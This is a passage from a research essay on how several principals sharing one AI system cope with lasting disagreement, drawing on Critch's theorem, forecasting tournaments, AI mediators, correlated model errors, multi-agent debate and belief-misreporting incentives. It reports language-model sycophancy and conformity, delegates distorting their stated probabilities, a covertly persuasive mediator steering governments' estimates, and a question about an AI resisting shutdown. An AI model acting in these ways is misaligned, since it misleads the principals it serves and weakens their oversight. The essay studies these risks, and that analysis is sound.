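| Too little weight on others' evidence | Moving | People respond less to a fact because somebody else found it |
| Unfinished exchange | Moving | Estimates change with more thought or clearer questions, without any news |

Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards a mixture of the first two, suggesting that the groups started with different priors and got little new evidence about AI from discussion alone. The clearest sign of distrust came from two questions about other people changing their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative event would be superforecasters becoming worried about AI. For the concerned group, one of the most informative would be a fall in the estimates of five well-known alignment researchers, who study how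 to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the second question said such a fall wouldn't affect them at all. One explained that such people "seem to think very differently to me".

Two participants, whom the report calls Riley and Claire, disagree about AI and also about what Riley will come to think of it. Riley put the risk at 30%. This estimate would fall to 15% if at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates by 2030, and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Riley gave the first outcome a 20% chance, so Riley's possible later estimates average 30%, as they should. Claire gave it a 1% chance, which implies that Riley's later estimate should average almost 34%.

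Distrust is hard to separate from a difference in priors, because someone who thinks the other side started from bad assumptions has good reason to discount its conclusions. A track record could in principle tell the two apart by giving each side grounds to trust the other. But the two groups showed similar skill in the tournament, so their scores gave neither side a guide to whose long-term judgement to trust.

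Underweighting others' evidence can't explain the stalemate on its own. If the median sceptic had heard the concerned group's 25% and given it only 30% of the weight, the new estimate would have been (0.7 × 0.1%) + (0.3 × 25%), or about 7.6%. The actual final figure of 0.12% corresponds to a weight of less than 0.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives a higher weight, because it treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% as a large step, but still only about 3%. People who merely discounted each other's views would also converge if they kept exchanging revised estimates, and the participants had many chances to do so over eight weeks.

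There is good evidence that the exchange was unfinished too. The organisers asked one question twice, about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Thought alone changed the concerned participants' beliefs, as Critch said it does. Given ten minutes to answer, they treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. Given an hour, the median participant thought it would make an existential catastrophe less likely, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

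Participants were also poor judges of what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because of the attention policymakers were paying to AI. This makes Critch's theorem harder to apply, because it requires each principal to specify in advance how every possible observation would change their expectations.

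Some of the remaining gap may have come from participants interpreting the questions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when they asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, worried participants may have pictured a system defying governments, while sceptics pictured a trivial incident that met the wording. Both groups might have reacted in the same way to the same event. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise separates premises about definitions from factual, causal and moral ones.

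Stable opinions don't show that people have common knowledge of them either. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-term estimates of the risk, so even after four months of discussion they lacked mutual knowledge of one another's beliefs. In the smaller study, participants could read one another's forecasts and reasons, and their summaries suggest that they understood them. Yet some still thought the other group had misunderstood their arguments, and the organisers never asked them directly whether they felt understood. Similarly, two governments whose estimates haven't changed for a year might each be able to state the other's case but believe that the other couldn't do the same.

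## Whether AI systems can settle their principals' disagreements

Two governments that each doubt whether the other understands them could use an AI system to carry their arguments back and forth. Critch's paper and Critch and Russell's both allow for this in footnotes that require only a persistent disagreement the AI cannot mediate. If an AI could settle a factual dispute before the principals signed, they wouldn't have to build a bet on it into the policy. It might act as a go-between that hears both sides, or each principal might send an AI delegate to talk to the other's.

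An AI go-between can spare the parties much of the conversation they would otherwise need to reach agreement. Two governments that refuse to show each other their sources could let an AI system read both sets of files and announce only the probability that the files together support. They get this pooled estimate in one step if they share a prior, if neither withholds anything, and if the system reads the files correctly. This doesn't resolve a difference in priors, because the system would need a prior of its own, and at least one government would have no reason to adopt it.

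The best-known AI mediator between people is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised a draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Researchers have since applied techniques from human mediation to disputes between AI models, instructing the models to look for the source of a disagreement instead of defending fixed positions.

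But people can endorse the same statement without believing the same things. Two governments that put the chance of an attack at 70% and 30% could both sign a text saying that the danger deserves close attention. They would have common knowledge of the text, as principals have of a contract, but might still not know each other's estimates. A mediator that works in private may give them even less common knowledge. If it tells each government separately that the other has moved to 50%, neither knows what the other has heard.

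### Exchanging probabilities or actions

Delegates need to decide what to tell each other. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for pairs of AI agents that see different things and can't share everything they see. They began with a puzzle called the chained-parity task.

In a small version, delegates for Alice and Bob must choose between action 1 and action 0. There are three hidden signs, each equally likely to be plus or minus. Alice's delegate sees the first and third, and Bob's sees the second. The probability that action 1 is right is

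0.5 + 0.20 S₁ + 0.15 S₂ + 0.10 S₃

where S₁ is the first sign, S₂ is the product of the first two and S₃ is the product of all three, counting plus as 1 and minus as −1. Neither delegate can work this out alone, because S₂ and S₃ depend on signs that both of them hold.

Suppose the signs are plus, minus, plus. Then S₁ is 1 while S₂ and S₃ are −1, so action 1 has a 45% chance of being right and action 0 is slightly better. The table shows each speaker's estimate of the chance that action 1 is right.

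| Round | Speaker | Estimate when they exchange probabilities | Estimate when they exchange actions | Action announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's delegate | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | Bob's delegate | 55% | 55% | 1 |
| 3 | Alice's delegate | 45% | 70% | 1 |

Alice's delegate doesn't know the second sign, so the last two terms average out to zero and it starts at 70%. Bob's delegate can tell from this figure that the first sign is plus. It adds what it knows about the second sign and replies with 55%. It would have replied with 85% if the second sign had been plus, so Alice's delegate can tell that the second sign is minus.

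If the delegates exchange only actions, Alice's delegate learns nothing from the second message and stays at 70%, because Bob's delegate recommends action 1 at 55% and would also have recommended it at 85%. This is a lasting agreement in the sense that Bedaywi and colleagues use, since each delegate would make the same choice whatever sign it held. The delegates have also agreed on the worse action, which happens in a quarter of cases. With these weights, the overall loss in accuracy is small. Delegates that exchange actions choose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for delegates that exchange probabilities.

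Shi and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of signs. Delegates that exchange exact probabilities take in one more sign each round until they have pooled everything, if every sequence of signs gives a different total. Delegates that exchange actions never take in more than the first sign if its weight is larger than the second's. Small neural networks trained on a version with 30 signs behaved as the theory predicts over five rounds.

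The advantage disappears if the delegates misreport their probabilities. Shi and colleagues model two common faults of language models, misplaced confidence and sycophancy, which here means leaning towards whatever the other side has just said. The distorted report is

0.5 + c × (own estimate − 0.5) + λ × (last message − 0.5)

An accurate delegate has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose Bob's delegate has c = 0.8 and λ = 1, which makes it slightly underconfident and very deferential. After hearing 70%, it reports 74% if its own estimate is 55%, and 98% if its own estimate is 85%. Alice's delegate expects to hear either 55% or 85%, so it mistakes 74% for a distorted 85% and gets the second sign wrong. It ends up 95% sure of an action that has a 45% chance of being right. Exchanging actions and staying at 70% would have done less harm.

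A correction fitted to earlier conversations with known outcomes can repair this. When Bob's delegate reports 74% after hearing 70%, the correction would change the 74% to 55%, the delegate's real estimate. Shi and colleagues proved that in this model such a correction recovers the speaker's real estimate for any positive c and any λ, if the previous message was accurate. The corrected messages are also conversation-calibrated, the condition that let Collina and colleagues drop the assumption of perfect Bayesians.

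### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then tested agents on mazes, which require spatial reasoning. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with one route from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two agents each see a random half of the squares. They exchange messages for four rounds before every move, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

Small networks trained on these mazes did better with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. In one position where the right move was down, the first agent gave 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down. The second replied with 89% for down, and by the fourth message the probability of down had reached 99%. When the researchers added overconfidence and sycophancy to the messages, performance collapsed. A correction that used both the current and previous messages restored almost all of it.

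This was much harder for general-purpose language models. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, on 30 mazes with ten attempts at each. All four are now well behind the strongest systems. Stating probabilities instead of exchanging moves did not improve results for three of them, and helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly. A correction fitted to 100 other mazes at least doubled each model's average success rate, compared with its uncorrected probabilities after four rounds.

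Part of that gain arises because the correct move in these mazes is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the fitted correction did. For GPT-5, the fitted correction was slightly better than this rule after several rounds, which suggests that GPT-5 could make some use of its partner's uncertainty.

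The researchers also tried asking a model the same question ten times and sending the frequencies of its answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-5.4-nano. Sending the whole response, including any reasoning, worked worst. Success fell almost to zero for both models, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map. So delegates may pool less information by sending each other long explanations than by sending one well-calibrated figure.

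The agents in the maze shared a goal, and the correction relied on mazes with known solutions. As with conversation calibration, two governments couldn't fit such a correction to a question that arises only once. Their delegates would also have to work out what the other side was hiding, which some models do badly. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families in games with hidden information, including simplified poker and liar's dice. The models' stated beliefs misplaced 25% to 29% of the probability, compared with the beliefs that follow from equilibrium play. The models also didn't reliably act on their stated beliefs. In situations where a model's choices responded to the state of the game, those choices matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points less often than chance for OLMo.

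### What agreement between models is worth

Even if the delegates agree, they may not have pooled any information. Konigsberg, in the draft paper *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models because they have no beliefs. A model's answer is a sample from a probability distribution over text, so one model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing in the world or in its evidence has changed. Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement" and thinks it gives nobody a reason to revise their view of the question. On this account, agreement between models that learned from similar text doesn't give anyone a reason either, because it comes from how developers built them.

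The argument goes too far, because something without beliefs can still provide evidence. Konigsberg remarks that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold, but its reading is still evidence about the weather. The agents in the maze each had half of the map, so their messages carried information whether or not they had beliefs. The same is true of delegates that have read different governments' files. Konigsberg's warning applies best to copies of one model that have read the same files, because a second copy then adds very little information.

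How much another model adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, treat consensus as weak evidence when the models share a base, and estimate a panel's effective size as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the panel is worth n independent opinions. If ρ is 1, it is worth one.

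In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the errors of nine models from seven developers were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same quality. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent.

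The governments might hope to avoid this by choosing delegates from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why that helps so little. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, the fraction that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two AI delegates each misjudge 20% of claims, both will be wrong about the same claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families. At a 20% error rate, those correlations would raise the rate of shared error to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively. In their data, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and a second way of reading the models showed a slight rise across families instead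 of a fall. Choosing more accurate delegates would help more than choosing unrelated ones. When the researchers used the models' written answers and adjusted for a tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Principals can catch some of these shared mistakes without knowing the truth themselves. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about each claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look the same as correct agreement.

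Voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

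Consensus is more informative when mistaken models tend to give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defends using agreement between independently trained models to choose among answers, and reports that this can beat models built to grade reasoning step by step. In its analysis, the method's success depends on the models' errors being uncorrelated. A wrong answer to a long calculation could be almost any number, so two models are unlikely to reach the same one by accident. But whether a third country has a weapons programme is a yes-or-no question, so every mistaken delegate gives the same wrong answer.

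Debate gives the delegates a chance to correct each other, with mixed results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that in a simplified model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from one round to the next. Bayesians exchanging new evidence would do better, since their belief in the truth would rise on average. In practice, even copies of one model can benefit from debate. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates in which three copies of a model discussed a multiple-choice question. In 253 of them, the majority answer was right at the start and wrong at the end. Always keeping the first majority answer would have prevented 251 of these losses, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections.

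Other comparisons favour having models check their own work over having them debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that copies of a model do better this way than when they debate without guidance. It attributes part of the damage from debate to conformity, which it traces to training that rewards models for being agreeable. But in a follow-up with models that reason before answering, Li and colleagues found that private revision left fewer correct answers than debate did. Conformity is a particular danger for a principal, whose delegate may abandon a sound estimate because the other side's delegate sounded sure.

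Delegates' reports of agreement can also depend on their instructions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. When the models were told to seek common ground, 71% to 96% of their replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee. When they were told to test the other side's position, only 10% to 19% did. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last choice was the same as its first. If two governments told their AI delegates to seek common ground, the delegates could therefore report strong agreement while still disagreeing.

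### A mediator that can persuade

People may change their views more than the delegates did, because AI systems have become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

Persuasion seems to work much better when it is open than when it is covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested both on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In the covert version, a chatbot added arguments against the user's view of an economic policy to any conversation that touched on it. After eight weeks, opinions had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued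 openly.

The first result is reassuring about an assistant that a principal uses for other work, but the second is more relevant to a mediator, which talks openly and at length about the question in dispute. If a mediator could move two governments' estimates of the probability of an attack as far as this chatbot moved opinions, it could lower one from 70% to 49% and raise the other from 30% to 51%. The estimates would then be two points apart, although neither government had learned anything about the third country. Ministers with their own analysts are probably harder to persuade than people in an experiment. The forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks hardly changed their views, but they had no AI mediator.

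The governments couldn't use the figures alone to distinguish this from an agreement based on shared evidence. A mediator that aims only at agreement might tell each side that the other has a strong case whatever the files contain, so neither side could use that message to rule anything out. The mediator could also influence which estimate they agree on. If it brought both governments to 80% instead of 50%, they would agree just as closely but might give their shared AI far more aggressive instructions. The company that trained the mediator would then influence the policy without being one of the principals.

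Principals should sometimes be suspicious when a mediator gets them to agree. If two governments have already pooled their evidence and differ only in their priors, a mediator has no more evidence to pass on. It may still bring them to agree honestly, by finding that they meant different things by "attack" or by helping one of them finish its reasoning. If it did neither, it has only persuaded one of them to give up its prior.

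Chang and Chang propose measures for debates between models that could help here, though they haven't tested them. One is the share of movement in belief that coincides with new evidence. If a government's confidence in a claim falls from 70% to 55% when it sees new satellite photographs, and then to 50% after a conversation that brings in nothing new, 15 of the 20 points coincide with new evidence, so its score is 75%. They treat the remaining quarter as a sign of sycophancy. That is too harsh on people, who can have good reason to change their minds just by thinking, as Critch pointed out.

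Another of their checks is to repeat a debate with the roles or the speaking order changed and see whether the verdict stays the same. Two governments can't be reset to negotiate afresh, but they could repeat the negotiation with their delegates or take the dispute to a second mediator from another company. If the second mediator led them to a different figure, they would know that the first had influenced the result. If they reached the same figure, that would be weaker evidence that neither mediator had influenced it, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

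## What a joint design loses when beliefs are still moving

If principals stop talking too early, the beliefs they give their AI are ones they would soon have dropped. The cake bet is a way to measure this loss, because whether it is a good deal depends on where Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% came from.

### A bet on private hints

Suppose Alice and Bob both start by thinking that red and green are equally likely. Each then gets a private hint about the colour, from independent sources that are each right 90% of the time. Alice's hint points to red and Bob's to green, so each is 90% sure of a different colour and expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that receives only these figures will follow the same policy as in Critch and Russell's example.

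Once each party works out what the other's hint was, the two hints cancel. The probability of a red cake with these hints is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, and the probability of a green cake with them is the same, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. Both parties therefore now give each color a 50% chance. The bet is worth 15 to each and sharing is still worth 20, so if the robot carries out the signed policy, each party gets a quarter less than they would have from sharing.

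Ideal reasoners would not have signed. Given Alice's hint, there is an 82% chance that Bob's hint also points to red, in which case he will refuse the bet. He accepts only in the other 18% of cases, when her real chance of winning is one half. So if he is willing to sign, she should refuse, as in the no-trade theorem. But people in laboratory experiments give too little weight to what others know, so real principals could easily overlook what the other's willingness implies.

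Principals can also lose something when they want the same thing and have no difference in beliefs to bet on. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at even odds that their boiler has a faulty valve. Each then notices an independent sign that is right 90% of the time, and both signs point to a fault. Each now thinks a fault is 90% likely, but the two signs together make it 98.8% likely. When principals share a utility function, Critch's rule starts by acting on the weighted average of their probabilities, which here is 90%. If calling an emergency engineer is worthwhile only above 95%, the robot will wait until morning, even though the combined evidence justifies the call.

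### How much movement the bet can stand

The bet is worth 30 times a party's confidence in their own colour, so it is worth more than the 20 from sharing only while that confidence is above 2/3. Alice's recorded 90% can be up to 23 percentage points too high before she would do better to share. For both parties to prefer the bet, both must be above the threshold, so their probabilities for red must be more than a third apart. By Neeman's sharpened version of Monderer and Samet's bound, parties with a common prior can't be that far apart once their posteriors are common p-belief for a p above 2/3.

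Whether Alice and Bob stay above the threshold depends on how much of their confidence comes from their priors. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which Alice could reach from prior odds of 3 to 1 and a hint that triples them. If Bob's prior and hint are equally strong in the opposite direction, sharing the hints cancels them out and returns each party to their own prior.

| Prior confidence in own colour | Reliability of each hint | Confidence before sharing hints | Confidence after | Value of the bet after |
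|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 15 |
| 60% | 86% | 90% | 60% | 18 |
| 67% | 82% | 90% | 67% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 22.5 |
| 90% | no hint | 90% | 90% | 27 |

A robot that knows only the figures from before the exchange can't tell these cases apart, and Alice may not be able to either. Suppose she has heard Bob's figure and thinks there is a probability q that it comes entirely from his prior, which would leave her at 90%. Otherwise it comes from a hint as good as hers, which would put her at 50%. Her confidence is then 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), which is above 2/3 when q is above 5/12, or about 42%. So she can reasonably sign without common knowledge that the disagreement is settled, even if she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bob knows something she doesn't.

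The stakes in the cake example are low because the loser only goes without cake. Each duellist put his chance of winning at 85%, less than two percentage points above the chance he needed, so a small drop in confidence would have made the duel a mistake by his own judgment. Two governments that let a shared AI retaliate automatically are more like the duellists.

### Agreement that rests on error

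Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end it. The others treasure the old way of life and expect only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to build, because the citizens' reasons contradict each other, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

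Mongin shows that, in standard expected utility theory, if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for incompatible reasons. Principals who have to bargain over an AI will usually meet both conditions.

People can also agree about a fact, reason correctly and still be wrong. In a set-up that Mongin uses, two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own and put it back. Suppose they know that nine balls in ten are black, and both draw a white one. If someone asks whether the two balls differ in colour, each will say that this is 90% likely. An AI that recorded both answers would treat a falsehood as 90% likely. A person with a black ball would have said 10%, so anyone who knew the set-up and heard both answers could work out that both balls were white. The two people would therefore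 drop their shared belief as soon as they heard each other's answers.

Economists have proposed tests to screen out such agreements. A deal passes the no-betting test only if some single belief would justify it for everyone, and the cake bet fails. But the test allows some deals between people who disagree. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million, and Barry, an investor who puts its chances at 30%. He supplies the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and would expect more if he shared her optimism. The deal passes because their disagreement isn't the reason for it.

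A regulator can apply the test without asking what anyone believes, since it depends only on the parties' utilities and the possible outcomes. But a bet can pass because of an outcome that nobody expects. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 units of income or invest them together. The investment returns 3 units to Abigail alone in one state, 3 to Bart alone in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so each is betting against the other. The investment still passes, because both would expect to gain if they thought all three states were equally likely. A principal who wanted a bet approved could therefore add a state that pays everyone well, even if nobody thinks it will happen.

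Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, close this gap by considering only the parties' own beliefs and weighted averages of them. A choice is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under all of these. Their example is a $100 bet between two economists, one 90% sure that a pillow has a natural filling and the other 90% sure that it is artificial. They must cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner then pays $50 for a new one. Each expects to make $35. But under any shared belief, the bet only moves money between them, and replacing the pillow leaves them $50 worse off in total.

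The cake bet fails this test too. Suppose Alice's belief is correct, so the bet is worth 27 to her and only 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and otherwise split it, the result would still be worth 27 to her but 6 to Bob. The robot could make a similar improvement under any average of their beliefs.

Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion for cases in which a planner is sure that somebody has made an error, such as trusting a noisy signal too much. They set aside differences that come only from priors. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work and asks which beliefs a planner should use when worried that the affected people's beliefs are distorted. Neither approach gives two governments a reason to call off a bet if they have pooled their evidence and each still thinks its own prior is reasonable.

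### Fairness and the risk of no deal

Critch told Filan that a shared AI could hurt people who sign up because of a false belief. In Critch's example, a guest agrees to record a podcast without knowing that the recording software doesn't protect private data well, and is later harmed by this mistake. An AI that settles bets penalizes such mistakes at every step, so a principal who forecasts poorly keeps losing influence. Critch thought that if the theorem ever did serious harm, it would most likely be because someone just ran the formula for people who found it appealing at the start. Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward people with better information and seem stable. Critch replied that they concentrate resources in the institutions that predict best, and that many people object to this.

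However, the principals may sign only because of the bet, for example if Alice and Bob could each get 25 from a robot of their own. Exchanging their hints would end that deal, because neither the bet nor sharing would then be worth 25. But given all the evidence, they would be right to buy separate robots. The case for letting principals bet in ignorance therefore depends on harm that neither of them counts, such as the danger an arms race poses to other countries.

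Exchanging information can also make cooperation possible, because the value of going it alone depends on beliefs. Suppose two governments could share an AI worth 20 to each, or race to build their own, with the winner getting 30 and the loser nothing. If each is 80% sure of winning, each expects 24 from the race and refuses to share. But if their confidence comes from intelligence reports that cancel out, exchanging the reports would bring both to 50%. Each would then expect 15 from the race and would do better by sharing.

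### What a principal gains by lying

Any design that allows for changing beliefs needs the principals to report them, and Critch's rule can reward a false report. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree only because their priors differ, and the robot starts with equal weights. Alice falsely reports a 50% chance that the cake is red. If it is red, she still gets 5/6 of the weight, because Bob gave red only a 10% chance, and she gets the whole cake. If it is green, she has 36% of the weight instead of 10%, which is enough to get her half the cake. The table shows what each principal expects according to their true beliefs.

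| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by claiming 50%, whatever the other does. If both lie, they share the cake and lose the gains from the bet, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that a person should never end up worse off for stating their preferences to a collectively controlled AI. The same guarantee fails for beliefs here, because if the robot treated silence as 50%, Alice would do better to say nothing than to state her true belief.

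The temptation to lie is strong here because the robot's choice jumps from one division of the cake to another. In the border example, a government that cared only about its expected weight would have reported honestly. With a true forecast of 0.6, it expected to hold 52% of the weight after the first month if it reported 0.6, and about 51.5% if it reported 0.5 or 0.7. Critch mentions other reasons to lie. For example, a party might exaggerate its fallback to win more weight, or distort its beliefs to make the AI's decisions seem more important to itself.

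### Five ways to allow for movement

The principals can try to finish learning from each other before the AI starts work, by exchanging evidence or trading it for influence. They can also let their beliefs keep changing and reduce the resulting losses through continuing reports, scheduled renegotiation or limits on bets.

| Design | How it works | Main reason to misreport | Effect on commitment | What must still be common knowledge |
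|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange before signing | Principals share their evidence and then choose a policy | To learn the other's evidence while hiding one's own | Either can walk away better informed | How reliable the evidence is, and that nobody is holding any back |
| Information for weight | A principal gives up some influence in return for evidence | To make one's evidence look more valuable | The price is hard to undo if the evidence turns out to be useless | The terms of the trade and how the AI will use it |
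| Continuing reports | Principals tell the AI when their beliefs change | To steer the policy | A principal who is losing may claim a change of mind | How the AI uses reports, but not what they contain |
| Scheduled renegotiation | The policy expires on a fixed date | To exaggerate one's fallback | Bets are secure only until that date | The date, and which gains and losses carry over |
| Limits on bets | The policy caps what a principal can lose | To make a bet look like something else | The loser has less reason to leave | The policy and the limit |

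Suppose that, before they sign a deal, Bob reveals that his hint pointed to green, and Alice falsely says that she had no hint. Alice now thinks green is 50% likely, while Bob still thinks it is 90% likely. She proposes that she get the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, they will split it three times in four, and Bob will get it all the other time. Bob expects 0.9 × 22.5 = 20.25 from this deal, slightly more than from sharing, and Alice expects 22.5. Given both hints, Bob should expect only 11.25. He could protect himself by asking why Alice was offering the deal, but it would be safer for both to disclose their evidence at the same moment or give it to a go-between.

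The principals can end the exchange while they still have more to learn. Alice's odds of 9 to 1 stay above the threshold of 2 to 1 unless Bob's evidence reduces them by a factor of 4.5 or more. If she is confident that he has nothing so strong, and he is equally confident about her, more talk won't change their decision. But they need to judge correctly how strong the remaining evidence could be, which is hard when one side's sources are secret.

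Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for what Bob knows. She would have trouble judging how much weight to give up, because she can't tell what the information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to give up any. Her loss would also not be proportional to the weight she gave up. With the original beliefs, Alice could cut her weight from 50% to 19% and lose nothing, because the bet would still be the best policy. If it fell just below 2/11, or about 18%, her expected utility would drop from 27 to 18.

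Critch also proposes having each principal state their posterior as a function of the other's, then using a fixed-point theorem to select a pair of posteriors consistent with both functions. Suppose Alice starts at 90% for red and Bob at 10%, and each agrees to move halfway from their starting figure to the other's final one. The only stable pair has Alice at 63% for red and Bob at 37%. Each is then less than 2/3 confident in their own colour, so they should share the cake.

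As Critch notes, there may be several stable pairs, and it is unclear how to choose between them. If two governments each promise to adopt the other's final estimate of the chance of an attack, any shared figure is stable. They could settle on 5% or 95%, and would give their AI very different instructions in each case. Even a unique solution may be wrong. If Ann and Ben each have one sign of a faulty valve and follow the halfway rule, both stay at 90%, although their combined evidence supports 98.8%. The method also rewards stubbornness. If Alice falsely says that nothing will move her from 90%, Bob moves to 50%, and the average of their beliefs rises from 50% to 70%.

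Principals would keep telling the AI about changes of mind that their POMDPs don't cover, such as those from further thought or private evidence. These reports should affect only how the AI treats later observations. If they could also change how it treated earlier ones, no bet would be binding. After seeing a red cake, Bob could say that he had come to expect red the night before. In the border example, the calmer government's weight fell to 23% after three sightings. If that government then adopted the other's forecast of 0.6, its weight would stay at 23% whatever happened next. Otherwise, it would fall below 2% by the tenth sighting in a row.

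The principals needn't learn each other's beliefs, because the AI can do the calculation from private reports. But its actions may show what they reported. If the household robot calls an engineer when Ann's evidence alone wouldn't justify it, she can infer that Ben's evidence also pointed to a fault. Two governments with secret sources may not want to reveal that much to each other.

States already write scheduled renegotiation into treaties. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* presents a model in which states are unsure how an agreement will divide its benefits and learn from experience. The greater this uncertainty, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Random variation in results makes renegotiation less likely. Haftel and Thompson (2018) similarly argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements* that states reopen investment treaties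 when they learn new information about the consequences of their commitments.

Fixing a date in advance to reconsider the bet has an advantage over letting either party ask to cancel it, because raising the subject on that date reveals nothing about what either party has learned. If Alice instead asks Bob to cancel the bet before the cake arrives, he can guess that she has had bad news about red. That makes him more confident of green, so he refuses. The date has to fall before the observation that settles the bet, since whoever has just lost will always want to start again.

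Some agreements let any party leave at any time. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models the case where one of two parties is favoured but neither knows which until disputes arise. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the other is favoured, and such agreements generally last too long or end too soon. Vaguer terms make them last longer by slowing this learning. A shared AI that published its weights every month would speed up the learning. The governments at 77% and 23% would both know which of them was losing, and the loser might leave before its forecasts had been fairly tested.

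Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed an international project to build artificial general intelligence. Its *Article Series* favours explicitly interim governance arrangements, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. In *An international project to develop AGI*, voting power depends on investment, and the United States holds 52% of the votes. A government that forecasts badly keeps its vote, so it avoids the loss of influence that worries Critch. But most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them based on its own beliefs. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which gives the other members more reason to discuss what they know.

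The robot could limit the bet by tossing a coin, carrying out the bet on heads and splitting the cake on tails. If Alice and Bob stay at 90%, each expects 23.5, which is 3.5 less than from the full bet. If they move to 50%, each expects 17.5, which is 2.5 more than from the full bet. A designer could instead set a minimum weight for each principal, so that a long run of bad forecasts never removed a government's influence entirely. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives related rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Those rules are for people with different preferences, so a designer who applied them to bets would still have to decide whose probabilities to use in measuring harm.

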